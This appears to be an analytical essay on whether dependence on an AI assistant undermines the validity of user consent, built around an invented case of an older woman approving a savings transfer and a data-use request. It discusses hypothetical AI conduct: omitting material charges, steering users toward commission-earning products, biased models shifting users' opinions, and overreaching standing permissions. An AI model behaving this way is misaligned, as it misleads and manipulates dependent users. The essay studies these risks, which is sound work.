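# When reliance on an AI assistant undermines the validity of user approval

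## What an approval is supposed to do, and how reliance could undermine it

AI assistants advise people and act for them, for example by sorting mail, paying bills and running errands that take many steps. The companies that run them, the providers, ask users for permission to do things such as make a payment or reuse what the user has typed. These requests rest on the idea that a person's consent can make acceptable what would otherwise wrong them, provided the person can understand what they are agreeing to and could refuse. A user who has come to need the assistant for company, or to know about or manage their own affairs, may not fully meet those conditions. Bioethicists, lawyers and automation researchers disagree about whether such a user's approval is still valid.

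An invented case illustrates the disagreement. Ruth is 68. For two years an assistant has handled her mail, paid her bills and answered her questions about her health. She used to keep the household accounts, but she no longer knows when the gas bill is due or which account it is paid from. She chats with the assistant most evenings and enjoys it. One evening it tells her that her £30,000 in savings earns very little where it is, and that it has found a fund with better returns. A button marked "allow" appears below a four-line summary. Ruth reads the summary and clicks the button without opening the fund's own documents. A few minutes later a second request appears, to let the provider use her conversation history to personalise offers, and she clicks "allow" again.

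Ruth is of sound mind and made both clicks deliberately. The story leaves open how the fund will perform and whether the provider earns a commission on it, because people disagree about whether either matters.

### What consent changes

If a stranger moved £30,000 from Ruth's account into a fund without her consent, the stranger would wrong her, even if the fund did well. If she had consented, the same transfer would be a service. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) calls this kind of consent permissive because it releases other people from duties they would otherwise owe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many philosophers, following Heidi Hurd, say consent has a moral "magic" that turns a wrongful act into a rightful one.

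People consent to an act under some description of it, and that description determines what they have permitted. Ruth agreed to "a fund with better returns". If the fund locks her money away for five years and the summary left that out, it is doubtful that she permitted the lock-in.

An approval is the act of saying yes, such as clicking "allow", whether or not it is valid. An authorization is an approval that makes the approved action morally or legally permissible. The provider's records prove that Ruth approved twice, but they cannot show that she authorized anything, because a yes-or-no record does not distinguish enthusiastic endorsement from reluctant acceptance (Farzulla, 2026, *The Axiom of Consent*).

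### Two senses of informed consent

An influential account of what makes a yes an authorization comes from medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) observed that people use "informed consent" to mean two different things. One is a patient's act of autonomous authorization. The other is a status that a consent acquires once the staff who obtained it have followed their institution's rules.

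A patient's act counts as informed consent only if the patient acts intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others, and thereby authorizes a professional to do something. The word "substantial" keeps the standard achievable. Faden and Beauchamp reject the view that true informed consent is never possible, and they think many patients give it.

Ruth's approval was intentional, since she meant to click and meant the money to move. Whether she understood it is harder to judge. That depends on whether she grasped the facts that matter, for instance that the fund can lose money, and not on how much anyone told her. A physician having a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent with no disclosure, and by the same reasoning a long prospectus that Ruth never opens adds nothing to her understanding. Freedom from control, which philosophers often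 call voluntariness, concerns whether the choice was hers or somebody else's.

The requirement that Ruth authorize is easy to overlook. Faden and Beauchamp contrast authorizing with going along. A patient may assent to a treatment plan because the doctor has in effect given an order, much as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal, and neither has given permission. A person who authorizes uses their own authority to give someone else the right to act, takes on some responsibility for the result, and understands that saying yes does both. After two years of clicking "allow", Ruth may have stopped authorizing and started merely going along.

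Ruth may still be in charge, however. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously put every treatment decision in a doctor's hands. A defender of Ruth's click could similarly say that she decided long ago to let the assistant run her finances and that the transfer falls under that decision. This is a serious reply, but it depends on her having made that earlier decision, which the click doesn't show. It also means that she authorized the assistant to choose a fund, which is different from choosing this fund herself. The provider presumably thought that difference mattered, since it asked her about this fund.

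Consent can be valid under institutional rules even when the patient has not autonomously authorized anything. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form is valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. An autonomous authorization can also fail to meet the rules. In their example, Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation, but the hospital still lacks effective consent. Faden and Beauchamp still see a use for rules, because institutions need something they can monitor and courts need something they can assess, but they treat the patient's autonomous act as the benchmark. Other things being equal, better rules yield more autonomous authorizations, reject fewer of them,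 and accept fewer approvals that are not autonomous. Anyone who defends rules that stray far from this benchmark has the burden of proof.

By that benchmark, a provider can have a flawless consent log in which very few of the approvals are authorizations. Ruth's two clicks may satisfy every rule that applies to them, but that would settle only what the provider can prove, not whether it has wronged her.

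Applying this account to AI assistants requires some caution, because Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, where it developed. They allow, however, that the underlying idea could extend to withdrawing money from a bank or hiring an agent, which is close to what Ruth did. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study led from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) explicitly extend the idea to assistants. They examine how a relationship with an assistant might interfere with the standard medical conditions for consent (capacity to consent, a voluntary decision, enough information).

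Capacity matters least of these in Ruth's case. She is able to make decisions about money, but that does not guarantee that she used that ability that evening. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competence and voluntariness are not enough, because the person must also understand what she is authorizing.

### Reliance and dependence

Reliance means acting on the assistant's output without checking it fully. This is often reasonable. If the assistant has paid Ruth's bills correctly for two years, she has good reason to let the next one through. Researchers call the bad cases overreliance, usually defined as adopting an output that is wrong or delegating when delegation is undesirable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) repeats this definition. It works well for counting errors but is a poor test of consent, because whether Ruth authorized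 the transfer depends on the circumstances when she clicked. How the fund performed afterward would not change whether her approval was valid.

Dependence is reliance that the user cannot easily give up, because of lost skill, practical need or attachment. Many writers use the word more loosely. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) apply it to any technology that people have built into their routine because it is useful, and do not regard such dependence as bad in itself. Many of the 119 software practitioners they surveyed said they went to a language model before the documentation or a colleague, but still verified its output. People can therefore use a model heavily without accepting its output unchecked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, has stricter coding rules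 that are closer to the sense needed here. They do not classify people who consult an AI across many areas of life as dependent if those people still function independently and have other resources that work.

Dependence on AI assistants is hard to measure. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, yet they did not score as dependent on the existing scales, many of which borrow from the study of addiction. Respondents described dependence as constant use, efficiency and handing tasks over, and said their own abilities were fading as a result. Ruth's forgotten gas bill fits that description better than a model of craving and withdrawal, although people of 68 may not depend on assistants in the way students and interns do.

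One questionnaire separates two kinds of dependence on language models. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, asked 387 regular users in Turkey to rate statements about their main language model. The answers fell into an instrumental group, about tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"), and a relational group, about companionship ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). The same two groups appeared in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026). There, people who used a model several times a day scored higher than less-than-daily users only on the instrumental part, so how often Ruth opens the assistant is a poor guide to how attached she is to it.

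When assessing consent, we need to divide instrumental reliance further, because relying on an assistant to know things and relying on it to get things done cause different problems. That makes three kinds of reliance, and Ruth may have all three at once.

A user who depends on an assistant for information may not understand what she is approving. Ruth knows only what the assistant told her about the fund. Suppose its summary omits an exit charge. Someone who still read the financial pages, or had a friend who did, might wonder about charges and check. Ruth has lost the habit of checking, and she would now think to ask only the assistant.

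Depending on an assistant to get things done can make approval less voluntary, because refusing may mean losing that help. Suppose Ruth fully understands the data request and dislikes it, but believes that refusing will switch off the feature that pays her bills. She says yes because she cannot run the house without it. Gabriel and colleagues call this material dependence, meaning a relationship that a person would lose materially by leaving. Their example is a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a programme that helps people navigate cities, because the assistant already does the job. Each such decision removes an alternative, so leaving the assistant can become harder even if nobody intends this.

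Emotional dependence can make approval less voluntary because of how the user feels about the assistant. Imagine that Ruth understands the fund and would lose no service by declining, but the assistant has "worked hard" on the search and saying no feels unkind. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with companion chatbots, argues that affection for an AI can be meaningful and harmless, and that the problem starts when reliance becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, for example when a person defers important judgments to the system. If Ruth says yes to avoid disappointing the assistant, she looks much like Faden and Beauchamp's patient who submits.

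Faden and Beauchamp's condition is freedom from control *by others*. Gabriel and colleagues note that emotional dependence can arise without the developer intending it, since people see human qualities in these systems more or less involuntarily. If nobody set out to steer Ruth, it is unclear who, if anyone, controlled her, and the views later divide on this point. One can conclude that her choice was free, or that the condition was written with human manipulators in mind and needs widening.

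### Approving an action and approving a use of data

Ruth's two approvals looked alike on the screen. They differ in what she would have to know to give them well.

The transfer is an action with an amount, a destination and a date, and she can check a week later whether it happened. But an assistant's action is often one of many. To move the money, the assistant may also close a savings account, answer a questionnaire about her appetite for risk and accept the fund's terms. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that what a person needs to know to judge one action may lie elsewhere in the sequence, a problem that older permission screens did not have. Each step can look harmless while the whole does something the user would have refused. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know not only whether an action was allowed,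 but also whether it matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. An assistant overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for, and it has more room to do so under a standing permission, which is an approval given once that covers later actions of the same kind.

Some actions can't be undone. Ruth can sell the fund, perhaps at a loss, but she may not be able to reopen an old account on its old terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, valid consent requires more understanding and freedom as the intervention becomes riskier and weightier, and as the person carrying it out has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A click that is enough to approve the gas bill could be far too little to approve a £30,000 transaction.

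Ruth's second approval, "Personalise offers", sets no limit on which offers, from whom or until when. Her history contains two years of questions about her health, which she asked to get answers. Gabriel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information is shared according to the norms of its setting, so a medical history may properly go to a team of unfamiliar doctors but not to the patient's colleagues. Using Ruth's questions for marketing instead of advice changes the setting. The effects are also remote. If next year she sees only more expensive travel insurance because she once asked about chest pain, she will probably never connect the two.

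*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns against treating consent as static, since an AI agent may keep acting on consent that a user has withdrawn, and downstream recipients may already have stored the data. Gabriel and colleagues also doubt that accepting terms once, at first use, can cover everything that follows, because users cannot foresee all the uses.

Dependence is only partly to blame for this. Few people of any age, however self-reliant, could estimate how a stored conversation history will affect them over ten years. Dependence makes that judgment harder, and with the data request it adds the worry about losing the assistant. The two approvals can also reinforce each other. A provider that has permission to study Ruth's history to tailor offers can learn which sort of offer she accepts, and may then describe the next fund in the words most likely to persuade her.

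### Four views of Ruth's approvals

The view most favourable to the provider is that Ruth is a competent adult who had a fair chance to read and refuse, so both approvals are valid even if they were unwise. A second view is that dependence alone can leave her with too little understanding or freedom for her approval to authorize anything, even if everyone behaved well. Others draw on the law of undue influence and look at how the stronger party behaved. If somebody exploited her dependence, the transfer is voidable, meaning it is valid until she has it set aside. Still others would rely less on approval and protect Ruth through duties that bind the provider whatever she approves.

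Part of the disagreement is about principle, and part depends on questions that evidence can help answer. Do users examine what they approve, or do automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated system and overlook evidence against it) and habituation (declining attention to a familiar prompt) lead them to approve without looking? Do attachment and deference change what people agree to? Is consent to data use freely given when refusing would mean losing the assistant? And can independent advice, a delay or a right to withdraw make Ruth's approval valid again?

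## The case that a competent adult's approval stands

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, English law presumes that Ruth can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she lacks capacity. An unwise decision is not enough to establish that. People must also take "all practicable steps" to help her decide before they treat her as unable to. The Act's explanatory notes suggest, for example, bringing in an expert to help a person express their views. Someone can therefore need help with a decision and still be the one who makes it.

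People who think Ruth's approvals stand take the same attitude to her reliance on the assistant. Nobody made her hand over the bills, and a person who lets a skill lapse because someone else will do the job has chosen how to spend her time. Plenty of people don't know when their gas bill is due because their husband or wife pays it. On this view, relying on an adviser does not by itself invalidate an approval. An approval fails only if something went wrong in how it was obtained, such as a lie, a threat or the provider withholding information it owed her.

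On this view, the adviser has a duty to inform, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) illustrates. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Her doctor did not warn her, believing that women told of the risk would choose a caesarean and that this was against their interests. Complications followed, and the baby was born with serious disabilities. The court found for Montgomery, reasoning that patients are adults who can understand risks, accept responsibility for them and live with the consequences. Doctors must therefore take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor ought to realise that it would matter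 to this particular patient. Medical negligence law does not govern investment funds, but the same reasoning implies that Ruth should hear about the exit charge before she makes a choice she will have to live with.

### Declining to know more

An adult may also decline information or leave the decision to someone else. In a passage of the judgment quoted in the Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the judges accept that a patient can tell her doctor she would rather not discuss the risks, just as she may ignore the leaflet that comes with her medicine. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow advises doctors that patients may still say "You decide" once the consultation has covered and compared the options.

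Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, explains why ignorance need not invalidate consent. Whoever asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, which usually means disclosing the relevant facts. If the asker has done that and the other person chooses not to read, she is responsible for her ignorance and cannot complain afterwards that she agreed only because she didn't know. Most of us tick boxes saying we have read terms that we haven't. Dougherty thinks we take responsibility for what we missed if the terms are of reasonable length. A person can even take on the risk of something she tried and failed to understand, so long as she has a rough idea of how likely and how bad the outcomes are.

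Dougherty illustrates the limits of this with a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic who shares no language with the refugee can pull them out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic mimes moving the refugee and gets a thumbs-up. Although the medic has done everything possible to explain, the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk or the alternative. By this standard, Ruth may skip the fine print, but she has to know that she could lose a large part of her savings and that she can leave them where they are. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich ask for less in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. They require only that she understand that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is consenting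 to.

It also matters whether a person knows that she is missing something. *All you Need is Trust?*, a study of people who joined a genomic research project in Sri Lanka, found that some seem to have consented knowing that they did not fully understand the project. Others misunderstood how they would benefit, without realizing it. Someone who knows that her understanding is incomplete can choose to go ahead anyway, but nobody can waive information that they believe they already have. So Ruth waived the fund's documents if she saw the link and decided not to read them, but not if she thought the four lines were the whole story.

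### Consenting on trust

People often skip the documents because they trust whoever wrote them. In a smart-home study, *"A Question of Trust" and "a Leap of Faith"*, some participants skim-read the information before agreeing to take part. The gaps in their knowledge did not worry them because they trusted the research team.

Kongsholm and Kappel (2017), in *Is consent based on trust morally inferior to consent based on information?*, argue that consent based on trust does no worse than consent based on information at protecting the four things valid consent is supposed to protect: autonomy, voluntariness, freedom from manipulation and freedom from exploitation. On autonomy, in a passage that BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor* quotes, they compare research with ordinary life. We often make decisions that affect our well-being by trusting the person who proposes them, and in the right circumstances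 nobody calls this irresponsible. If joining a medical study on trust is similar in the relevant respects, we should judge it the same way. A similar argument could be made for the other values. A person who trusts may be just as free to refuse as one who has read everything, and a slanted prospectus can manipulate even a careful reader.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* supports this way of testing consent. She argued that consent procedures matter because they give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. She denied that they matter because they secure autonomy, since they protect timid and conventional choices just as much as bold and reflective ones. She observed that formal consent spread through medicine and financial services as less personal relations displaced older forms of trust, and that institutions like it partly because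 it protects them from lawsuits. Longer forms do not restore that trust, and she would instead offer people a limited amount of accurate information, easy access to more, and an easy way to withdraw consent where possible. Someone who stops at the first layer of information has judged that it was enough. Ruth's four-line summary, with the fund's documents a click away, looks a lot like that first layer.

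*Trustworthiness as information* goes further and argues that knowing someone to be trustworthy can itself satisfy the requirement that a person understand what she consents to. People who delegate a task often rely more on trust than on any description of what will happen. On this view, if Ruth knows that the assistant is reliable, that knowledge would make up for what she does not know about the fund.

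All of this depends on the trust being deserved. Kongsholm and Kappel claim only that trust-based consent is no worse than information-based consent "under appropriate conditions", and they require evidence that the trusted person or institution is trustworthy. Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, doubts that the two kinds of consent are separate, since a researcher who takes the trouble to explain a study gives people a reason to trust them. In a comment on Segerdahl's post, the physician Matthew Cote adds that patients trust doctors on the assumption that the doctor wants only what is best for them. A doctor who needs recruits for a trial can't promise that, and neither can a provider that earns a commission on the fund.

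### Approving a policy instead of each act

Even if Ruth knew too little about this fund, she may have earlier approved a policy of letting the assistant choose investments for her. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, defend this kind of approval for medical databases, whose future uses nobody can list in advance. They call it a fallacy to think that only specific consent is valid. If I ask a friend to order for me in a restaurant, I have made a perfectly good choice without knowing what I will eat. But I do need to know things such as how my friend will choose and what they will be trying to achieve.

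Members of the public seem to agree, up to a point. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, people rated whether a woman had validly consented to give her eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 6.49 when she had received specific information, 5.79 when she had received broad information and 4.87 when she had received none. But some of the patient experts interviewed for *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* found the general information on broad consent forms unintelligible and doubted that agreeing to it was consent at all.

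To have approved a policy, then, Ruth would have needed to know roughly how the assistant compares funds, whether it looks for safety or growth, and whether it gives any weight to what the provider earns. A commission matters even to someone who thinks adults should live with their choices, because people who let somebody choose for them need to know whose interests that chooser will serve.

The policy must also cover the case at hand. O'Neill points out that consenting to something does not mean consenting to everything that follows from it. In the Alder Hey hospital case in Liverpool, some parents objected that they had agreed to the removal of tissue, not organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right. Ruth's arrangement with the assistant began with gas bills. "Look after my money" may well include moving her savings, but that does not show that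 she agreed to the move.

Explicit limits on an agent's authority would remove some of the doubt about what the user approved. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes European identity rules under which an electronic certificate could state that an agent may spend up to €100 on a named person's behalf. If the agent exceeds its authority, the purchase generally does not bind the user. Experiments on standing permissions could test whether people set sensible limits.

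### When checking is worth the trouble

A policy of not checking can be rational. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's actions goes wrong, and Ruth loses the whole sum when it does. Her expected loss from not checking is 5p on a £50 payment and £30 on a £30,000 transfer.

Now suppose that she values her time at £12 an hour, so that a five-minute check costs her £1. Checking the £50 payment is a bad bargain even if the check catches every error. Over 1,000 such payments she would spend about 83 hours, worth £1,000, to prevent a single £50 mistake. On the transfer, the same five minutes would be very well spent. In general a check is worthwhile when

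p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the action goes wrong, q is the share of errors that the check would catch, L is the loss and c is the cost of checking. With a perfect five-minute check, the break-even point is a payment of £1,000. Reading the fund's documents for an hour would cost Ruth £12, which is worth it if she would catch more than 40% of errors.

A sensible person in Ruth's position would therefore approve most requests without looking and check only a few. So clicking without looking can't by itself show that she has stopped making decisions.

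The weak point is the figure of one in 1,000, because Ruth has little evidence for it. If the assistant has paid five bills a week for two years without a mistake, it has made 520 correct payments. By a standard statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials), she can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in 170. She would need about 3,000 correct payments to be equally confident of one in 1,000. Choosing a fund is also a different job from paying a bill. If the assistant picks an unsuitable fund one time in 50, and a typical mistake costs a tenth of the money, skipping the check costs her an expected £60, or five times the cost of an hour's reading. Expected values probably understate the case for checking, because losing her savings at 68 would be much worse than losing £50 on 600 separate occasions.

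So Ruth's reliance was reasonable for the bills but not for the transfer. On the view that her approval stands, she showed poor judgment but still gave valid approval, because adults are allowed to be unreasonable with their own money.

### Who would lose if dependence voided approval

If dependence on an assistant voided a user's approvals, the rule would fall hardest on old or disabled people, who are often the ones an assistant helps most. A blind man might use an assistant to read his post, compare energy tariffs and pay for things, and be unable to give it up easily. Under this rule, no bank or shop could safely act on his approvals. He would need a sighted relative to confirm his purchases, which may be just what he got the assistant to avoid. Someone who used the same assistant out of laziness, and could stop tomorrow, would keep full power to make contracts.

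If a user's approval were invalid, somebody else would have to decide for them. Dougherty argues that where valid consent is impossible, others must act in the person's best interests. That makes sense for the medic treating the refugee, who is under rubble and cannot learn the risks. It's much less attractive for Ruth, who can say what she wants and learn what she needs to know.

*Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* reports a similar complaint in medical research, where critics call it paternalistic for the law to forbid forms of consent that some people find acceptable. In the economic model in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), users and developers invest less in AI agents if an online platform can block a user's agent at will. Zhang and Xu would protect an agent's access only if the user can revoke it, the agent stays within the user's existing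 permissions and it meets verifiable safety standards. Their argument is about platforms that block agents, but a legal rule that made dependent users' approvals worthless might discourage investment in a similar way.

The argument from exclusion is strong against voiding everything a dependent person approves, but it doesn't show that any particular approval is valid. It also has less force against a rule that would let Ruth, but not the other side, cancel the transfer, although wary firms might then avoid customers like her. O'Neill lists dependent people alongside prisoners and soldiers as people who often have ordinary capacity but cannot refuse. Defenders of the view can accept this, but they have to say that the inability to refuse undermines consent in such cases and that Ruth could refuse.

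### Trust that the assistant produced

Kongsholm and Kappel wrote about people who trust a researcher or a research institution, whereas Ruth came to trust a product over two years of conversation. A provider can design an assistant to sound warm, confident and attentive, so Ruth may trust it for reasons that have little to do with how well it picks funds. If her trust makes her approval valid, the provider seems able to secure valid approval through the assistant's design.

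Defenders of the view reply that this would be deception, which they already condemn. If the assistant told Ruth that it had searched the whole market when it had looked at three funds that pay a commission, her approval is invalid, and we can explain why without mentioning dependence. Rida notes that European law already recognises mistake, fraud and duress (including abuse of dependency) as grounds for invalidating consent, and that these apply when an AI agent is involved. Dougherty's account also covers some cases in which nobody lies. In one, a physician gives a patient a sedative for anxiety, the drug makes the patient less concerned about risk, and the patient agrees to an operation the physician proposes. The consent is invalid because the physician impaired the patient's ability to give it. The same principle might apply to an assistant that lulled Ruth before making its request.

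This works well enough when there is a falsehood or identifiable interference. But suppose that every line of the summary is true, that the assistant has paid 520 bills correctly, and that nobody at the provider meant its friendly manner to sell funds. Ruth has good reason to trust it with bills, but she has extended that trust to investments without good reason. One could stretch "deception" to cover anything that makes a person trust more than she should, but that would concede the critics' main point, that misplaced trust can undermine an approval even if everyone behaved well.

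O'Neill's safeguards also help less here. She says that people give genuine consent only if they can judge that nobody is deceiving them, which they can test by asking for more information. But Ruth would ask the assistant, and her satisfaction with its answers would be weak evidence that it wasn't deceiving her, since users tend to rate even disempowering conversations highly.

The requirement that trust be deserved raises a further difficulty, because it is unclear whether Ruth has to be able to tell that it is. If she does, she needs some evidence from outside the assistant, and the view then requires much more than a deliberate click by a competent adult. If it is enough that the assistant is in fact trustworthy, two people could click in the same state of mind and only one of them would have authorized anything, depending on how the provider had built the product. Israel (2024) argues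 that valid consent requires justified trust that whoever receives it will stay within its scope, and criticises philosophers for concentrating on the person who gives it. On this account, we have to look at the provider as well as at Ruth. That seems right, but it means that her competence isn't enough to establish that her approval is valid.

### The verdict on Ruth's approvals

On this view the transfer stands, provided the summary told Ruth that the fund could lose money and mentioned anything else she was likely to care about, such as an exit charge, a five-year lock-in or a commission. She could have opened the documents with a click, or left her savings alone. She should have spent an hour reading, but it is her money. If the fund falls by a third next year, she has made a bad investment, but her approval was still valid. If the summary left out the exit charge, and she would have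 refused had she known about it, her approval is invalid because the provider did not tell her something it should have. The same would be true for a young accountant who had never used an assistant before.

The data request is harder to defend. Sheehan and colleagues support broad consent for research that benefits the public, under a governing body that decides how researchers may use the data. They contrast this with a sandwich shop, where customers rightly decide what goes into their own lunch. Personalised offers are more like the sandwich than the research. O'Neill also warns that consent may not make an action legitimate if it is too vague, and "personalise offers" is very vague. A defender could still uphold Ruth's approval for whatever she would naturally have taken the phrase to mean, such as the provider suggesting a cheaper energy tariff because she had complained about her bills.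 That approval would not cover using her questions about chest pain to decide which travel insurance she sees. Even the narrow approval counts only if she could have said no and kept the assistant.

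## The case that dependence itself can invalidate approval

An approval can be invalid even though nobody lied, made threats or held anything back, as Dougherty's example of the trapped refugee illustrates. Some writers think long dependence on an assistant could put a user like Ruth in a similar position, even if the assistant is honest, the provider is careful and the fund is good.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) is about domain-specific autonomy in people who use AI systems to help them make decisions. Domain-specific autonomy is a person's ability to govern her own actions within one area of skill, such as medicine or money. To have it, she must be able to make informed judgments in that area, and the values she judges by must be her own. Ruth could lose this autonomy over her investments but keep it when she votes or chooses a doctor.

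Dependence could undermine a user's approval in four ways. She may be able to check the assistant only by asking it. The skill she needs to judge its advice may have faded. The consequences of refusing may have become too serious for her to consider it. And long use may have changed the values she judges by.

### Checking the assistant by asking it

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems rarely show visible signs of failure. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient has stopped holding their breath during a scan, but a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks much like a right one, and the system can be highly confident in an absurd output. Users fall back on general claims about the system's reliability, but they can't tell from these whether a particular answer needs a second look.

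Suppose the assistant overlooks a serious charge in one fund summary out of 20. If a friend of Ruth's also reads the documents and independently misses one such charge in 20, both will miss it in only one fund out of 400. If Ruth instead asks the assistant whether there are any charges, and it repeats its oversight four times out of five, she will miss the charge in one fund out of 25, though she would feel that she had checked either way.

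Most users have some other way to check what an assistant tells them. Ruth could open the fund's documents or ring her bank. The argument therefore depends on whether she would think to do so and could use what she found.

### A skill that has faded

Buijsman and colleagues collect evidence that people lose skills when software does the work. Financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and how to do their tasks unaided. Auditors who had mostly worked with audit support systems were worse at auditing than colleagues with similar experience. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. This loss of confidence may matter most for approval, because a person who doubts her judgment is less likely to overrule the system when she should.

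The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from professionals, who had a skill to lose, and some of it is self-reported. In another study, students who reviewed classmates' work with AI prompts did worse once the prompts stopped. That suggests they had not learned to review without help, which is different from losing an ability.

Ruth used to keep the household accounts, but she may never have known how to judge a fund. If so, dependence didn't take that ability from her, and she is in the same position as anyone who buys a fund on a bank adviser's recommendation. But she may have lost the everyday familiarity with her money that would have let her recognize that this decision was beyond her and that she should ask someone. None of these studies tested for that kind of loss in people who run a household.

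### When refusing costs too much

Henden's *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* uses the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account of voluntariness, on which a choice is involuntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. An alternative is unacceptable if it involves losses that no one could reasonably be expected to bear. The test depends on what she believes about her options, so a robbery victim who hands over her money for fear of being shot acts involuntarily even if the robbery turns out to be a prank. Conversely, someone who is literally unable to turn down a prestigious job still accepts it voluntarily if she does so for the pay and prestige.

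By this standard, Ruth's approval of the data request was involuntary if she gave it because she thought that refusing would stop the assistant paying her bills and that she could no longer cope without it. This is true even if the provider would not have withdrawn the service. It is also true even if she could have relearned how to pay the bills in a weekend, because on Henden's account an option is open to a person only if she believes she can carry it out. Her approval of the transfer is different because she could have left her savings where they were, and nothing in the story suggests that she thought otherwise.

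### Values that change with use

Long use might also change what Ruth wants. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased toward one side. The posts, and the opinions people gave afterwards, tended to favor the same side. Only 10% of people noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% when it didn't. In a second experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the AI's errors after the researchers removed it.

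Ruth may once have thought of her savings as something to keep safe. After two years of hearing that cash loses value, she may think first about returns. That could be learning, since inflation does erode cash. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimum condition for counting a change in values as a person's own. She must be able to become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They consider such changes harder to repair than lost skills, which may return once the person works without the AI.

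This is the most speculative route. Both experiments measured effects soon after people used the AI, and the claim that small shifts build up over years is a hypothesis.

### How much a yes tells us

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user could lose her autonomy to an assistant. The assistant might take over her decisions, or influence her without her noticing, for example by presenting one option as the caring one. She might also gradually stop forming her own reasons and stop consulting people who might disagree. Because she could be entirely satisfied with any of this and happily say yes, the paper concludes that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy, and that a system should "never treat agreement as authorization".

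The first of these conclusions is nearly right. Suppose Ruth clicks "allow" on 99% of the requests she would endorse after careful thought, and on 90% of those she would reject. If a request is equally likely to be of either kind, her click raises the chance that she would endorse it from 50% to only 52%, so it is very weak evidence. For someone who clicks "allow" just as often on requests she would endorse, but on only 20% of those she would reject, the click raises that chance to 83%.

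It is more sensible to read the second conclusion to mean that agreement is never enough by itself, because if we took it literally, nobody could authorize an assistant to do anything. Xu and colleagues would also ask whether the user had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed. We can use two older debates in bioethics to test whether such questions can be answered in practice.

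### Patients who mistake research for care

The therapeutic misconception is a patient's failure to see that taking part in research differs from receiving treatment. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) traces the term to interviews with psychiatric patients that Appelbaum and colleagues reported in 1982. A trial may assign treatment at random, restrict the dose and limit what else the patient can take. According to *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, such rules might be unethical in ordinary care because they interfere with tailoring treatment to the patient.

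*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes Horng and Grady's distinction between misconception and misestimation. A patient who misestimates knows she is in a trial but gets the odds wrong. How much this matters depends on the size of the error and on her circumstances. For example, a violinist who badly underestimates the risk of nerve damage in her fingertips has made a serious mistake. Horng and Grady hold that misconception is always a problem, because the patient is wrong about what kind of activity she has joined.

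Ruth could make either mistake. She might think the fund has a 5% chance of losing money when the true figure is 20%. Or she might assume that the assistant picks funds purely on her behalf, just as it pays her gas bill, when it is choosing among products that earn the provider a commission. It would then be selling to her as well as managing her affairs, possibly without any notice on the screen.

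Several writers have applied the idea to chatbots. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* suggests that inaccurate marketing and a user's bond with a mental health chatbot can lead people to overestimate how much it can help them. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *Fatal deception*, argues that this appears to have happened, citing seven lawsuits filed in California. But the research is still thin, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only two articles that mention the misconception.

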